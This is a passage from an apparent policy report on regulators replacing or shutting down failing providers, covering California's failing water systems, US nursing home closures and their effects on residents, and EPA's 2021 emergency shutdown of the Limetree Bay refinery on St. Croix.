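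A further condition is that state and local authorities have not acted to protect the people at risk, which makes section 1431 a backstop. Almost every state enforces the federal drinking water rules itself, so a state agency has usually done something by the time EPA considers stepping in, and EPA has to judge whether it was enough. EPA misjudged this in Flint, Michigan, where lead was leaching into the tap water. It issued an emergency order in January 2016, but its inspector general later concluded that it had known enough to act in June 2015, and that regional officials had believed the state's measures legally prevented them from doing so.

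EPA also needs this power less than one might expect. In the Alisal case, the Act's ordinary enforcement section was enough to obtain a receiver and a forced sale. When a small system's water has contained too much nitrate for years, speed is seldom the main difficulty. An emergency order can require the company to deliver bottled water, but if the company has no money, someone else will have to pay for it.

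### California's administrators

Since 2019 California has combined grants for failing systems with powers to replace or merge their operators, in a programme called SAFER (Safe and Affordable Funding for Equity and Resilience). One of its tools is the administrator, who does much the same job as a receiver. The difference is that the state board can appoint an administrator itself, without asking a court. Abhold and colleagues describe roughly this process:

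1. State or county staff identify a system that needs help and lacks the resources to hire it.
2. The board holds a public meeting in the community.
3. The board and the proposed administrator work out a plan and a budget. SAFER can pay if the system is failing and serves a disadvantaged community, meaning one whose median household income is less than 80% of the state's.
4. The board issues an order. The administrator may act as general manager or do a single job, such as supervising construction.
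5. The board reviews the administrator's work, which usually lasts until the system complies or joins another.

An administrator can be a county, a private water company, a non-profit or an engineering firm. The board says it uses the power sparingly because imposing an outsider can disrupt a community.

By the end of 2025 the board counted 15 active appointments and two completed ones. One of the completed ones was at Six Acres Water Company in Sonoma County, where the first administrator had asked to leave. A second is now in charge, and that appointment is among the 15 active ones. Only North Edwards Water District, which serves 944 people, seems to have come out of administration. This is a poor record so far, though the board made nine of the 15 active appointments in 2024 or 2025, and most of these systems need new pipes or wells before an administrator can hand them back.

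Replacing the operator of a small system is expensive per person, as is running one, because few people share the fixed costs. The board has approved $12.9 million for the 15 active appointments, which cover 3,591 people, or about $3,600 per person. It approved nearly $1.2 million for Sierra Vista Water Association in Tulare County, which serves 44 people, or more than $26,000 per person. The money pays for running the system and planning a solution, and construction usually costs extra.

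### Merging with a neighbour

The state prefers consolidation, which means merging a failing system with a stronger neighbour. In a physical consolidation, the larger system lays a pipe to the smaller one and takes over its customers. In a managerial consolidation, the smaller system keeps its own well and pipes, but the neighbour handles billing, testing and operations. In both cases, the old operator usually dissolves.

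Most mergers are voluntary, but since 2015 the state board has been able to order one. The order also binds the neighbouring system, which may have done nothing wrong. A 2021 text from the California Legislature sets out the main conditions. The board can order a merger when the smaller system serves a disadvantaged community and either consistently fails to provide enough safe water or is at risk of failing. It can also act where a disadvantaged community relies on private wells that are failing or at risk. The board must first encourage the two systems to agree, normally give them at least six months to negotiate, hold a public meeting, and find that the merger is technically and economically feasible.

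Managers of larger neighbouring systems often have reasons to object. Abhold and colleagues report that these managers worry about having enough water to spare, legal liability, and paying contractors long before the state reimburses them. Residents of the smaller system may also object because they would lose control over their own supply.

East Orosi, a farming community of about 420 people in Tulare County, went through most of these steps. Its tap water contains too much nitrate, which can stop a baby's blood from carrying enough oxygen. Residents organised in 2005 and, after an engineering study, chose to connect to the neighbouring town of Orosi. The state board ordered the merger and in 2022 made the county the administrator of East Orosi's system. According to Valley Voice's *East Orosi celebrates groundbreaking to achieve safe water* (2026), the utility in Orosi gave its support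 in 2024, after years of uncertainty, and construction began in April 2026. Residents were still relying on bottled water then, 21 years after they first organised.

Other orders have also moved slowly. The California State Water Board's list of consolidations gives dates starting in August 2015 for Soults Mutual Water Company's consolidation with the city of Tulare, with completion estimated for December 2026. In its latest count, the board had five mandatory consolidations in process, including East Orosi's, covering only 925 people in total. The board's power to order consolidations may have a wider effect, because a neighbour that expects an order has a reason to agree to a voluntary merger, but these figures don't measure how often this happens.

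Abhold and colleagues report that 379 systems serving 3.66 million people came off the state's list of failing systems between 2019 and 2025, and that 210 consolidations took place in the same period. But a more detailed table in the same report lists 204 consolidations and classes only 40 of them as mergers of failing systems. Most of the systems that left the list must therefore have done so in some other way, such as by installing treatment or drilling a new well. At the end of 2025, 406 systems serving 645,279 people were still failing.

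### The limits of physical consolidation

A failing water system can be connected to a neighbouring system only if there is one nearby. In *Physical water system consolidation alone cannot resolve drinking water failure*, Sangha (2026) tested how often there is one in four counties of the San Joaquin Valley, a farming region where small systems fail especially often, using a screening method that the state published in 2024. For smaller systems that are failing or at risk, the method looks for a larger system within three miles that has enough capacity to take them on, then estimates the cost of connecting each pair.

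Of 210 eligible systems, 114 (54%) had a suitable partner. Connecting all 114 would cost an estimated $413.5 million, or about $3.6 million each on average, and nearly all the pairs met the state's tests for funding. The other 96 had no suitable partner, and 49 of those were already failing.

Sangha's *Physical Water System Consolidation in the San Joaquin Valley*, a set of maps that accompanies the study, places 64 of the matches in Kern County, 26 in Fresno, 22 in Tulare and two in Kings. It describes the results as screening-level estimates and does not prescribe a solution for any particular community. The real number of mergers could be lower, because some neighbours may not agree, or higher, if the state paid for longer pipes. A system without a match could still join a distant neighbour for management only, drill a new well, build its own treatment plant or put filters in people's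 homes. All of these options need someone to maintain the equipment afterwards, and the system usually lacked such a person to begin with.

They also need money, and California has less of it. The Los Angeles Times' *'Fiscal cliff' for drinking water fixes* (2026) reported in July that state officials expected yearly grants for drinking water projects to shrink by almost 90% by 2027–28, from $941 million to about $103 million. The smaller sum would cover a quarter of the pipes in Sangha's estimate and leave nothing for the rest of the state. By July, the number of failing systems had risen to 422. *It will go quick* (McEwen, 2026) reports that officials put together $171 million in one-time funding in October, which saved the programme for at least another year. If construction grants run out after that, the state can still send administrators to failing systems, but many of those administrators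 will be managing bottled water deliveries.

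## Nursing homes: when closing the service harms the people it protects

A nursing home provides housing, meals and medical care, and residents have to replace all three when it closes. Most are too frail to live alone, and many have dementia. A regulator that finds a home dangerous has to weigh the danger of leaving residents there against the danger of moving them.

### Ending payment within 23 days

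States license American nursing homes, but the federal government has much of the leverage because public money pays for most of the care. To receive this money, a home signs an agreement to take part in Medicare, the public insurance for older people, or Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees both. State inspectors visit each home regularly and after complaints. Their most serious finding is "immediate jeopardy", which the federal definition quoted in I Advance Senior Care's *Immediate jeopardy* describes as a violation that "has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, harm, impairment, or death".

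The Code of Federal Regulations' *Action when there is immediate jeopardy* lets the authorities either end a home's agreement within 23 days of the inspection or appoint a temporary manager to remove the danger. If the owner refuses to hand over control and the danger remains, the authorities must end the agreement by the same deadline. The home and the public may get only two days' notice. The Code's *Action when there is no immediate jeopardy* lets a failing home keep its agreement for up to six months.

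A home can formally stay open after its agreement ends, because it could keep its licence and serve people who pay for themselves, but few homes have enough of them. The economist Andrew Olenski (2023) found in *Reallocation and the (In)efficiency of Exit in the U.S. Nursing Home Industry* that only about 18% of residents in homes that closed paid privately. A home that loses Medicare also loses Medicaid, and according to I Advance Senior Care few homes survive losing both.

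The authorities also have milder measures, including fines. A Justice Department brief describes another, a restriction under which the government stops paying for new patients until the home complies. This protects people who have not yet moved in and forces nobody out, but it also cuts the home's income, which does little to help a home that is unsafe because it lacks money. A state can also ask a court to appoint a receiver, as it can for a failing water company.

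Regulators rarely close nursing homes. Advisory Board (2019), summarising a New York Times report, said that more than 440 had closed in the previous decade, most for financial reasons and only 36 for breaking health and safety standards. The count may be too low, since Olenski found 1,109 closures of all kinds between 2001 and 2014. Even so, enforcement closures are very rare compared with severe deficiencies, which inspectors cited in about one home in five in 2013 alone.

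### O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center

In the late 1970s the federal health department decided that Town Court Nursing Center in Pennsylvania no longer qualified for public payments. About 180 elderly people lived there. Six of them sued, arguing that they were entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. The government replied that the residents had not lost anything they had a right to, because public payments would still cover their care at another home. The Third Circuit sided with the residents in *Town Court Nursing Center, Inc. v. Beal* (1978).

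The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1980. Justice Stevens, writing for six justices, accepted that losing the home might harm some residents but held that they had no constitutional right to a hearing. Medicaid let them choose among qualified homes but did not entitle them to stay in an unqualified one. The government had acted against the home, and any hardship to its residents was indirect. Justice Blackmun agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, Justice Brennan dissented, and Justice Marshall took no part.

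The owner gets a hearing, though usually after the payments have stopped, and several federal appeals courts have found a hearing at that stage sufficient. The owner can therefore contest the inspectors' findings, but the residents, who stand to lose their home, cannot. Owners often argue to keep the place open, which is what the residents want. But an owner who has run out of money or decided to leave the business has little reason to argue.

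After *O'Bannon*, people who depend on a service must rely on legislatures and regulators to protect them when the government acts against the provider. The reasoning does not seem limited to nursing homes and would presumably also apply to people who depend on an AI service.

### What happens to residents who move

Gerontologists have worried since the 1960s that forced moves can kill older people, a harm they call "transfer trauma". The largest study here, by Olenski, compared 43,248 long-term residents who were living in a home about six months before it closed with 204,010 residents of similar homes that stayed open. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how the death rate changed in each group, so a constant gap between the two rates does not affect the result.

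In a normal quarter, about 7.2% of the comparison residents died. In the quarter of the closure, the risk of death for residents of closing homes rose by 1.14 percentage points, or nearly 16%, which amounts to roughly 490 extra deaths across the group. The share of residents hospitalized rose by 2.84 percentage points. Admissions for problems that good nursing can often prevent, such as infections, falls and bedsores, rose by 23%. This suggests that care got worse while the homes were winding down, perhaps because staff were leaving.

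After that the effect reversed. By the seventh quarter after closure, fewer of the displaced residents had died in total than Olenski would have expected without a closure. After three years the total was 1.23 points lower than expected, or about 530 fewer deaths. A plausible explanation is that most survivors moved to better homes, where inspectors had issued about 30% fewer citations for poor care. Early deaths among the frailest residents would have left a healthier group and could have lowered the death rate in later quarters, but they could not have made the total lower than expected, because the total includes them.

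Not all residents benefited. Among residents aged 80 or over, the risk of death rose by 2.40 percentage points in the quarter of closure, compared with 0.57 points among younger residents, and older and sicker residents did not benefit later. About a quarter of the homes faced little or no local competition. When one of these closed, deaths initially rose more than elsewhere, and no improvement followed. Residents of non-profit homes did not benefit either, wherever they lived.

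Some nursing home "closures" are only changes of ownership. An analysis of 33,110 sites over 40 years found that closures often reflect restructuring, according to McKnight's Senior Living's *Ownership Changes, Regulatory and Reimbursement Pressures Top Reasons for Nursing Home Closures* (2026). This probably didn't affect Olenski's results much, because he counted a closure only if no new nursing home was operating at almost exactly the same spot the next year, according to the appendix to *Disruption and Displacement in Health Care*, a revised version of his paper. A bigger limitation is that he pooled closures of every kind. Since most homes close for financial reasons, his averages may not describe what happens when a regulator forces one to close.

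Montoya, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Trauma*, found no clear increase in deaths or hospital admissions among people who moved between American nursing homes in 2019. They matched 1,375 movers with 1,375 people who stayed in the homes the movers had left. Within 90 days, 173 of the movers and 160 of those who stayed had gone to hospital, a difference that could easily be chance. The data rule out an increase of much more than half in the odds of admission. The estimate for deaths is much less precise because there were so few, and the data are compatible with movers having anything from about a quarter to nine times the odds of dying of those who stayed.

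Under 1% of the people in this study died within 90 days, far below the 7.2% per quarter in Olenski's comparison group. The study excluded hospice patients and required three months of continuous Medicare coverage after the move, which may have screened out people who died. It also required someone to stay behind in each home, so it can't have included many closures, and the researchers did not know why people had moved. The study is good evidence that an ordinary move between two working homes does not put many people in hospital, but it does not contradict Olenski's finding about closures.

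Moving may also cause harms other than death and hospital admission. In earlier research, the same team found that 20–30% of residents who moved got worse on a broader measure that included memory, mood, behaviour and physical ability. A Dutch doctoral thesis, *The impact of relocations within and between nursing homes* (2026), found that residents who moved had about the same risk of death and mood as those who stayed, but lost more of their cognitive ability and independence.

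Capezuti, Boltz and colleagues, in *Nursing Home Involuntary Relocation* (2006), followed 120 people who moved to 23 different homes after one Philadelphia-area nursing home closed. The share who fell rose from 51.2% before the move to 76.9% in the three months after it. The researchers found no other significant change in physical or mental health. They had no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect residents getting older and frailer, although an unfamiliar route to the bathroom in a new building is an obvious cause of falls.

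Only one of these studies deals specifically with a home that lost its certification because of poor care. *Staff Perceptions of Involuntary Nursing Home Closure and Relocation Processes* (Weaver, Roberto and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 34 staff at 21 homes that took in the closed home's 132 residents. The staff described late notice, distressed families and nearly empty medical charts. The study did not measure the residents' health, but a new home will find it hard to give the right care to a person with dementia who arrives with a nearly empty chart.

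### Planned and sudden moves

The most detailed evidence on sudden moves comes from Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma moved all their residents away, although the homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers five homes that had 328 residents at the time of the earthquake. The death rate afterwards was 2.7 times the earlier rate. Adjusted for age, sex and care needs, the change ranged from almost a threefold increase at one home to no clear increase at another.

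Distance did not explain the difference. Three of the homes evacuated without government help, and their residents arrived at places with only floor mattresses and went without medical supplies for three days. The home with no clear increase in deaths had government help and continuous care, and moved its residents only once. But it was a rehabilitation centre with its own medical service, and deaths still more than doubled at another home that had government help, so preparation cannot fully explain the difference. All five homes moved their residents, so it is hard to separate the effect of the move from that of the earthquake.

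A later study, *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (2016), compared evacuees with residents who stayed, covering 1,215 people at seven facilities. Evacuation was associated with 1.8 times the risk of death, and the first move out of the original home with 3.4 times the risk, while the disaster itself had no significant effect. Another analysis, *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, estimated that hurried evacuation shortened residents' lives by a total of 11,000 days. Exposure to 100 millisieverts of radiation, a high dose for the public, would have shortened the lives of residents and staff by a total of 5,800 days. If the homes had evacuated more slowly, radiation exposure before they left would have accounted for a loss of only 27 days.

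Moving people out slowly makes sense when the danger builds up gradually, as it does with low doses of radiation, but it makes less sense when residents are in immediate danger because nobody is giving them insulin.

Planned closures have had milder results. The English city of Birmingham closed 14 council-run care homes with about 237 residents, and social workers assessed people before the move and again after 28 days and 12 months. The University of Birmingham (2012) reported that 77% said life had stayed the same or got better. Among those in care homes, according to *Life got better when Birmingham closed "outdated" care homes, says study*, 59% reported better health and 31% reported worse. This evidence is thin. INTERLINKS, a European database on long-term care, records outcomes for only 74 people, who rated their own health. There was no comparison group, and people who had died could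 not be surveyed. *Depressive signs and daily life of residents when relocating* (2025), a Dutch study of a planned move to a new kind of housing, found signs of a temporary rise in depressive symptoms but no lasting changes.

Reviews of this research reach slightly different conclusions. *Forced relocation between nursing homes* concludes that moves without preparation carry more risk than orderly ones. Douglass, Zafar and Glasby (2023), in *What happens when care homes close*, found very little British evidence on outcomes for residents. Nobody has randomly assigned homes to fast and slow closures, and the fast ones usually involve a disaster or bankruptcy that is itself harmful. Planned closures are therefore probably safer, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

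The University of Birmingham's *Achieving closure* estimates that a local council needs at least three to six months to resettle residents safely. The American deadline for ending payment after a finding of immediate jeopardy is 23 days. Owners can close a home even faster. WFDD's *A St. Louis nursing home closes suddenly, prompting wider concerns over care* describes a sudden closure that displaced 170 residents.

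### The collapse of Skyline Healthcare

Joseph Schwartz started out in the 1980s as an insurance broker specialising in long-term care. Between 2015 and 2017 his company, Skyline Healthcare, took over about 100 nursing homes across the United States and ran them from an office above a pizzeria in New Jersey. Large chains were then leaving the business, often under financial or regulatory pressure, and leasing their homes to little-known firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer asked in *Questions about Willow Terrace owner after nursing home collapse* (2018) how carefully states had checked Schwartz before licensing him.

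The states learned how bad things were largely from Skyline itself. In March 2018 the company told Kansas that it could not meet its next payroll, according to KFF Health News' *Kansas Regulators Move To Take Over 15 Insolvent Nursing Homes*. On 27 April Schwartz telephoned about the South Dakota homes. According to a written account quoted in Dakota Free Press (2018), he said there was no capital, the state needed to put the homes in receivership, and "all residents are at risk". Inspectors who check bedsores and medicine charts are not well placed to notice that a company is running out of cash.

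The trade publication McKnight's reported these takeovers, which all happened within about six weeks:

| State | Facilities | Problem | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 31, including 10 assisted living homes | Missed payroll | A local consulting firm, as receiver |
| Kansas | 15 | Missed payroll | Mission Health, another nursing home company, as receiver |
| South Dakota | 19 | Risk of running out of food and medication | A receiver |
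| Pennsylvania | 9 | No money to run the homes | Temporary managers |

In Kansas, this kept more than 800 residents where they were. Officials hoped to hand the homes to a new operator within a few months (KCUR, 2018), but the handover took more than 18. Mission Health then became the permanent operator of all 15 homes (Skilled Nursing News, *Mission Health Formally Takes Over 15 Skyline Skilled Nursing Facilities*, 2019). The outcome was worse in Massachusetts, where several Skyline homes went into receivership in April 2019. Within days, Skyline surrendered its licences and the homes began to close.

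The news reports do not track the residents' health, so it is hard to know how much the takeovers protected them. Some residents may have been harmed earlier, while Skyline was running out of money. *When health care providers go bankrupt, patients pay the price*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, summarises research showing that bankrupt nursing homes lose more staff, use physical restraints more often, and send more residents to hospital soon after they arrive. A regulator that leaves an insolvent home alone to spare its residents a move may be exposing them to these harms instead.

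Other people bore much of the cost. About 1,650 employees in Nebraska got their wages late. Kansas planned to recover its own expenses, probably through the courts, but KMUW (2018) gave no figure. The federal government's loss is the best documented. In 2022 prosecutors charged Schwartz with failing to hand over $29.5 million in payroll taxes, and he pleaded guilty to tax fraud in January 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Joseph Schwartz, owner of defunct nursing home chain, pleaded guilty* (2024).

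Schwartz had blamed the collapse on banks that would not support the company. Skyline did run out of cash, but prosecutors said it had also kept withholding taxes from its employees' pay without passing them on. As with the water company owners who moved their assets into trusts, the regulators faced an operator that could not pay and had broken the law. They could replace it without first settling how much of the failure was due to lack of money and how much to misconduct.

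### Whether reluctance to close protects bad operators

Regulators have an understandable reason to hesitate to close a bad home. Deaths after a closure come within weeks, and families will blame the agency that ordered it, whereas deaths in a bad home that stays open are spread over years and look much like those in any nursing home. In Olenski's data, the benefits of closure took almost two years to outweigh the early deaths.

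Critics can reasonably object that this hesitation protects bad operators, because an owner who expects the regulator to keep the home open for the residents' sake has less to fear from an inspection. Olenski's results support the objection in areas with plenty of other homes, where total mortality among displaced residents three years after a closure was 1.82 points lower than it would have been without the closure. In areas with few homes, the results support the regulator's caution. Olenski suggests that governments aim subsidies at those areas, because a general subsidy would also keep poor homes open where residents have better ones nearby.

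The benefit of closing a home also depends on which home is closed. In the appendix to his revised paper, Olenski estimates that 82.4% of new patients at closing homes survived 90 days, after adjusting for how ill they were, compared with 83.6% at other homes nearby. The averages are close, but the worst closing homes were much worse than the worst of the others. Closing only those homes would probably do more good than the average closure. But a regulator would probably move residents out faster than a failing business, which typically starts about 90 days before it closes, so early deaths could also be higher. None of these studies measures the net effect.

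Replacing the operator answers much of the objection, because residents can stay in the home after a bad owner loses it. The case for caution applies mainly to closing a building, and less to removing its owner. But replacement needs a competent successor who is willing to take over. Kansas was fortunate to have Mission Health, which had entered the state in 2015 by taking over another insolvent operator's homes. Skyline had itself been a replacement for chains that wanted to leave. Bradley's *Skyline Fraud Charges Serve as a Warning to Inexperienced Operators* (2022) reports that Ohio, Kansas and Arkansas tightened their checks on new owners after Skyline collapsed. Pennsylvania did the same in 2023.

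## The Limetree Bay refinery: an emergency shutdown followed by bankruptcy

A regulator can shut an oil refinery without making anyone homeless, and its customers can usually buy fuel elsewhere. But the oil, gas and chemicals inside remain, and someone has to look after them. The Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, stopped production in May 2021, but workers did not finish removing the hazardous gas that EPA wanted removed until January 2026.

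### The restart

The refinery opened in the mid-1960s and was once the largest in the Americas, according to *Troubled refinery bankrupt after EPA shutdown* (Reilly, 2021). Its owner, HOVENSA, closed it in 2012 after losing $1.3 billion in three years. Limetree Bay bought it out of HOVENSA's bankruptcy in 2016. A later EPA analysis estimates that restarting it cost about $4.1 billion and involved more than 4,000 workers. Limetree had hoped to start by January 2020, when new rules on ship fuel would create a market for its products, but it did not try until late 2020. One of its investors announced on 1 February 2021 that production had resumed.

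About 21,000 people live or work downwind. Pollution during the refinery's earlier years had reached the island's only drinking water aquifer, and many households collect rain from their roofs in cisterns instead. EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) and the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2021) describe four incidents after the announcement. Most began in the coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Three involved the refinery's only working flare, a 230-foot stack that burns off excess gas, and the complaint links the flare to the fourth as well.

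| Date in 2021 | What went wrong | Effect on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Too much water entered a hot coke drum, and a mist of oil and water escaped through the flare | Oil on homes, cars and vegetable gardens, and in at least 70 cisterns |
| 19–25 April | Safety valves and sulfur-removal equipment failed, sending gas rich in hydrogen sulfide to the flare | Nausea; three schools and a vaccination centre closed |
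| 5–7 May | Maintenance at the coker released hydrocarbon fumes | Headaches and nausea; schools closed again, and the governor activated the National Guard |
| 12 May | Pressure rose in a coke drum, and fire engulfed the top of the flare | Oil on another neighbourhood, where the company told people not to drink their water |

On 23 April the gas entering the flare contained 565 times the permitted concentration of hydrogen sulfide, which smells of rotten eggs and is poisonous in large amounts. One of the refinery's two sulfur recovery units was already out of service when the other failed. From February to May, Limetree exceeded the hydrogen sulfide limit on more than 660 occasions.

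Limetree was unreliable about its own emissions. On 5 May it announced that its units were "operating normally" and that nothing there could be causing a smell. The next day an EPA responder smelled the fumes inside a closed car and felt sick all afternoon, and Limetree acknowledged the release. It had also never switched on five sulfur dioxide monitors that its permit required. EPA learned of a January release, probably at least as bad as the one in April, only after it had closed the refinery.

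Other refineries keep oil from raining out of their flares, so there was a known way to prevent these incidents. Limetree seems mainly to have lacked staff and competent management. Its health, safety and environmental department had five employees, although EPA would have expected 10 to 20 at a refinery of that size. When EPA requested information in April, the company asked for an extra 180 days, largely because that department was so busy. The complaint lists undersized equipment, broken backups and operator error among the causes, and attributes the pattern to "systemic operational and management failures".

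### How section 303 works

Limetree suspended production on 12 May, after the fire, and told EPA the next day that it was shutting down its process units. EPA issued its order on 14 May, after production had already stopped, and the order prevented Limetree from restarting the refinery at will. Emissions from the flare continued until 25 or 26 May.

EPA used section 303 of the Clean Air Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The procedure has five parts:

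1. EPA must have evidence that a source of pollution "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment.
2. EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its facts.
3. EPA can then ask a federal court to stop the pollution. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, it can issue an order itself.
4. The order takes effect immediately and lasts for up to 60 days.
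5. If EPA sues within the 60 days, the order continues for another 14 days, or for longer if the court allows it.

The word "is" makes the first condition a little stricter than the "may" standard in the hazardous waste and drinking water laws. The condition was still fairly easy to meet here because the refinery had already had four releases, and a contractor who modeled the April incident found enough sulfur dioxide at ground level to put people with asthma at risk.

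Section 303 gives the operator no hearing before the order takes effect. The main safeguard is the time limit, because a government that wants a longer closure has to go to court. The law was much stricter before 1990, when an order lapsed after 24 hours unless EPA sued, and EPA could act only if state and local authorities had not.

EPA has rarely ordered a shutdown this way. A spokesperson quoted by Reilly said this was the fourth time, but EPA wrote in 2022 that there had been about four earlier shutdown orders. EPA's 2025 instruction to staff to avoid shutting down energy producers would probably not have prevented the Limetree order, because it makes an exception for imminent and substantial threats to health.

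### Why EPA had to sue

The order gave Limetree one business day to state whether it intended to comply and whether it could. The company then had to hire independent auditors, at its own expense, to examine the flare, the coker, the sulfur equipment and the staffing. EPA had to approve the auditors, who could not have advised the refinery in the previous three years and could not work for it in the next three. The auditors had to send their reports to the company and the regulators at the same time, so Limetree could not comment on a draft first.

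Limetree had 56 days, until 9 July, to submit a plan for fixing what the auditors found. But the order would expire on 13 July, which left EPA four days to review the plan. The order did not require Limetree to carry the plan out. As stated in the complaint, the company could have restarted the refinery after 13 July without telling EPA.

The Justice Department sued on 12 July, which extended the order by 14 days. On the same day it filed an agreement with Limetree, the Justice Department's *Joint Stipulation* (2021), that set the reopening conditions. Before restarting any part of the refinery, Limetree had to:

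- give the government and the court 90 days' notice;
- submit, at least 90 days ahead, a plan that dealt with every audit finding and identified the repairs it would finish before restarting;
- eliminate any imminent and substantial endangerment;
- have air monitors working at nine sites for at least 30 days.

EPA also had to approve the plan, with changes if necessary. These conditions had no expiry date, which solved the problem created by the 60-day limit. They also continued to apply after the refinery was sold, because the bankruptcy court later required the buyer to join the agreement. The parties asked the court to pause the lawsuit, and the agreement left the government's claims unresolved.

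The agreement allowed Limetree to keep running its oil storage terminal and the equipment that supplied power and drinking water to the site and to workers' housing.

It also dealt with the shutdown itself. Oil and gas remained in the refinery's equipment, and flushing them out could require restarting some units that EPA had just closed. Limetree could do this only under an EPA-approved plan, with air monitors running. According to EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC*, the company completed the first phase of the shutdown on 31 July and planned to begin the second on 27 August.

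### Bankruptcy and sale

Limetree announced its bankruptcy on the day of the lawsuit. Its chief executive blamed "severe financial and regulatory constraints". The closure had cut off the refinery's income, but the project was already in difficulty. It had started about a year late, and its original sponsor had pulled out earlier in 2021, leaving a group of investors whose chairman called them "the reluctant owners". Limetree owed more than $150 million to its 30 largest unsecured creditors. It arranged to borrow up to $25 million, which it thought would be enough to maintain the refinery during the bankruptcy.

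In December 2021 two affiliated companies, West Indies Petroleum and Port Hamilton Refining and Transportation, won the refinery at auction for $62 million, about 1.5% of what Limetree had spent on it. Because the refinery sold, the court did not have to decide whether a bankrupt company could abandon a hazardous refinery. EPA (2021) had written to bidders urging them to read the audits, which described compliance problems. Port Hamilton asked the government that December which permits it would need, but bought the refinery before receiving an answer.

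EPA later said such a low price raised questions about whether the refinery was viable. A low price can attract a buyer to a hazardous site even if the buyer cannot afford to maintain it.

### Hazards in the idle refinery

In August 2022 Port Hamilton reported that a pile of petroleum coke, a charcoal-like by-product of refining, was smouldering. Maritime Professional's *Idled St. Croix Refinery Risks Explosion, 'Catastrophic' Releases* reports that a fire in the coke conveyor system burned for two weeks. EPA sent inspectors in September. EPA's *Port Hamilton Refining and Transportation LLLP 112(r) CAA General Duty Clause Inspection* (2022) records that 42 people, mostly contractors, worked at the site, which covers about 1,500 acres.

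The inspectors found exposed wires and leaking oil pipes. Valves and pipes on the ammonia containers were "in an advanced state of corrosion and disrepair", according to the report quoted in St. Thomas Source's *EPA Finds Refinery Faults* (2022), and there was a risk of a catastrophic release that could spread beyond the site. Ammonia can severely injure the lungs. By then the refinery had been shut for 16 months, but the 2021 purge had not emptied it.

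This time EPA relied on another part of the Clean Air Act, the general duty clause. It requires the owner of a facility that holds extremely hazardous substances to identify the ways they could escape, keep the facility safe and limit the harm from any release. Unlike an order under section 303, the duty doesn't lapse after 60 days, and EPA applied it to an idle refinery.

On 5 December 2022 Port Hamilton agreed to an order to remove the ammonia, liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and amine solutions, which refineries use to strip hydrogen sulfide from gas. V.I. Consortium, a local news site, reported more than 40,000 pounds of ammonia and 37,000 pounds of LPG. Before the removal could begin, contractors had to assess the corroded equipment and propose a method for EPA to approve. They started work in April 2023.

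EPA inspected the refinery again that September. The company said it had removed all the chemicals, but EPA found about 32,500 gallons of LPG, according to Pasquines' *Port Hamilton completes cleanup of hazards at oil refinery* (2024). A second order in August 2024 covered additional materials and two LPG units, and EPA approved the work plans in 2025. V.I. Consortium's *EPA Completes Hazardous LPG Removal at Port Hamilton Refinery* (2026) reports that workers removed the last 16,493 gallons of hazardous material, mainly LPG, on 21 January 2026 and destroyed the remaining vapours the next day.

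Corroded equipment and several rounds of approval caused some of the delay. But EPA did not order any removal until almost 19 months after the shutdown, following an inspection prompted by a fire. The first round of removal then left a good deal of gas behind. A full inventory of hazardous materials in 2021, with a deadline for removing each one, might have saved years.

Gilbert (2026) reported in August, in *EPA Completes Chemical Removal at St. Croix Refinery, Ends Air Monitoring*, that EPA had stopped monitoring the air for ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. The monitoring had probably ended months earlier, since EPA's staff left the site in January. The agency was still working to bring the refinery's wastewater discharges into compliance, three years after ordering the owners to apply for a permit. A trust dating from HOVENSA's bankruptcy is responsible for cleaning up the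 older groundwater pollution.

### Whether a restart needed a new permit

Port Hamilton had bought the refinery to run it and hoped to start in 2023. In November 2022, EPA told the company that it would first need a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit. In areas that meet national air standards, the Clean Air Act requires this permit before a company builds a large new source of air pollution or modifies an old one in a way that increases emissions. The applicant has to model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls. The St. Croix refinery was old enough to avoid these requirements unless somebody modified it.

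EPA based its argument on its Reactivation Policy, which dated from the late 1970s and under which it treated a plant that restarted after a permanent shutdown as a new plant. EPA presumed that any closure of more than two years was permanent, but the owner could rebut this with evidence such as regular maintenance, current permits and firm plans to reopen.

EPA had applied the policy inconsistently. In 2018 it told Limetree that the refinery had merely been idle since 2012 and did not count as new. It decided to stop using the policy in 2020, then reversed that decision in 2021 under a new administrator. It then told Port Hamilton that the 2012 closure had been permanent. It cited evidence that HOVENSA had intended to turn the refinery into a storage terminal, and argued that a plant needing $4.1 billion of work could hardly have been on standby. EPA also argued that Limetree's failed restart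 showed the refinery had not been ready even then.

The Third Circuit threw out the decision in July 2023. Smith (2023) wrote for the court in *Port Hamilton Refining and Transportation, LLLP v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that the law requires this permit for construction and modification, and that restarting an existing refinery is neither. He noted that the Act's section on visibility explicitly covered plants that had long been out of operation, and inferred that Congress would have included similar language here if it had wanted the same result. The court did not consider whether the refinery was safe to run, and did not need to decide whether EPA's change of mind was arbitrary.

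EPA's administrator abandoned the policy nationwide in a memorandum, *New Source Review Program "Reactivation Policy"* (Zeldin, 2025). A restart now needs the permit only if it involves a "major modification", which depends on the kind of change and how much it increases emissions. Port Hamilton could still need the permit, because EPA expected the refinery to require significant construction before restarting.

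The ruling did not concern the 2021 agreement, whose reopening conditions were separate from the permit. EPA had a sound practical reason to want a fresh review, since an idle refinery corrodes and air standards change. But the court found no basis for one in the permit law, so a regulator in this position would do better to require the review in the closure agreement. Gilbert described the refinery as still idle in August 2026.

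### What the closure achieved and who paid

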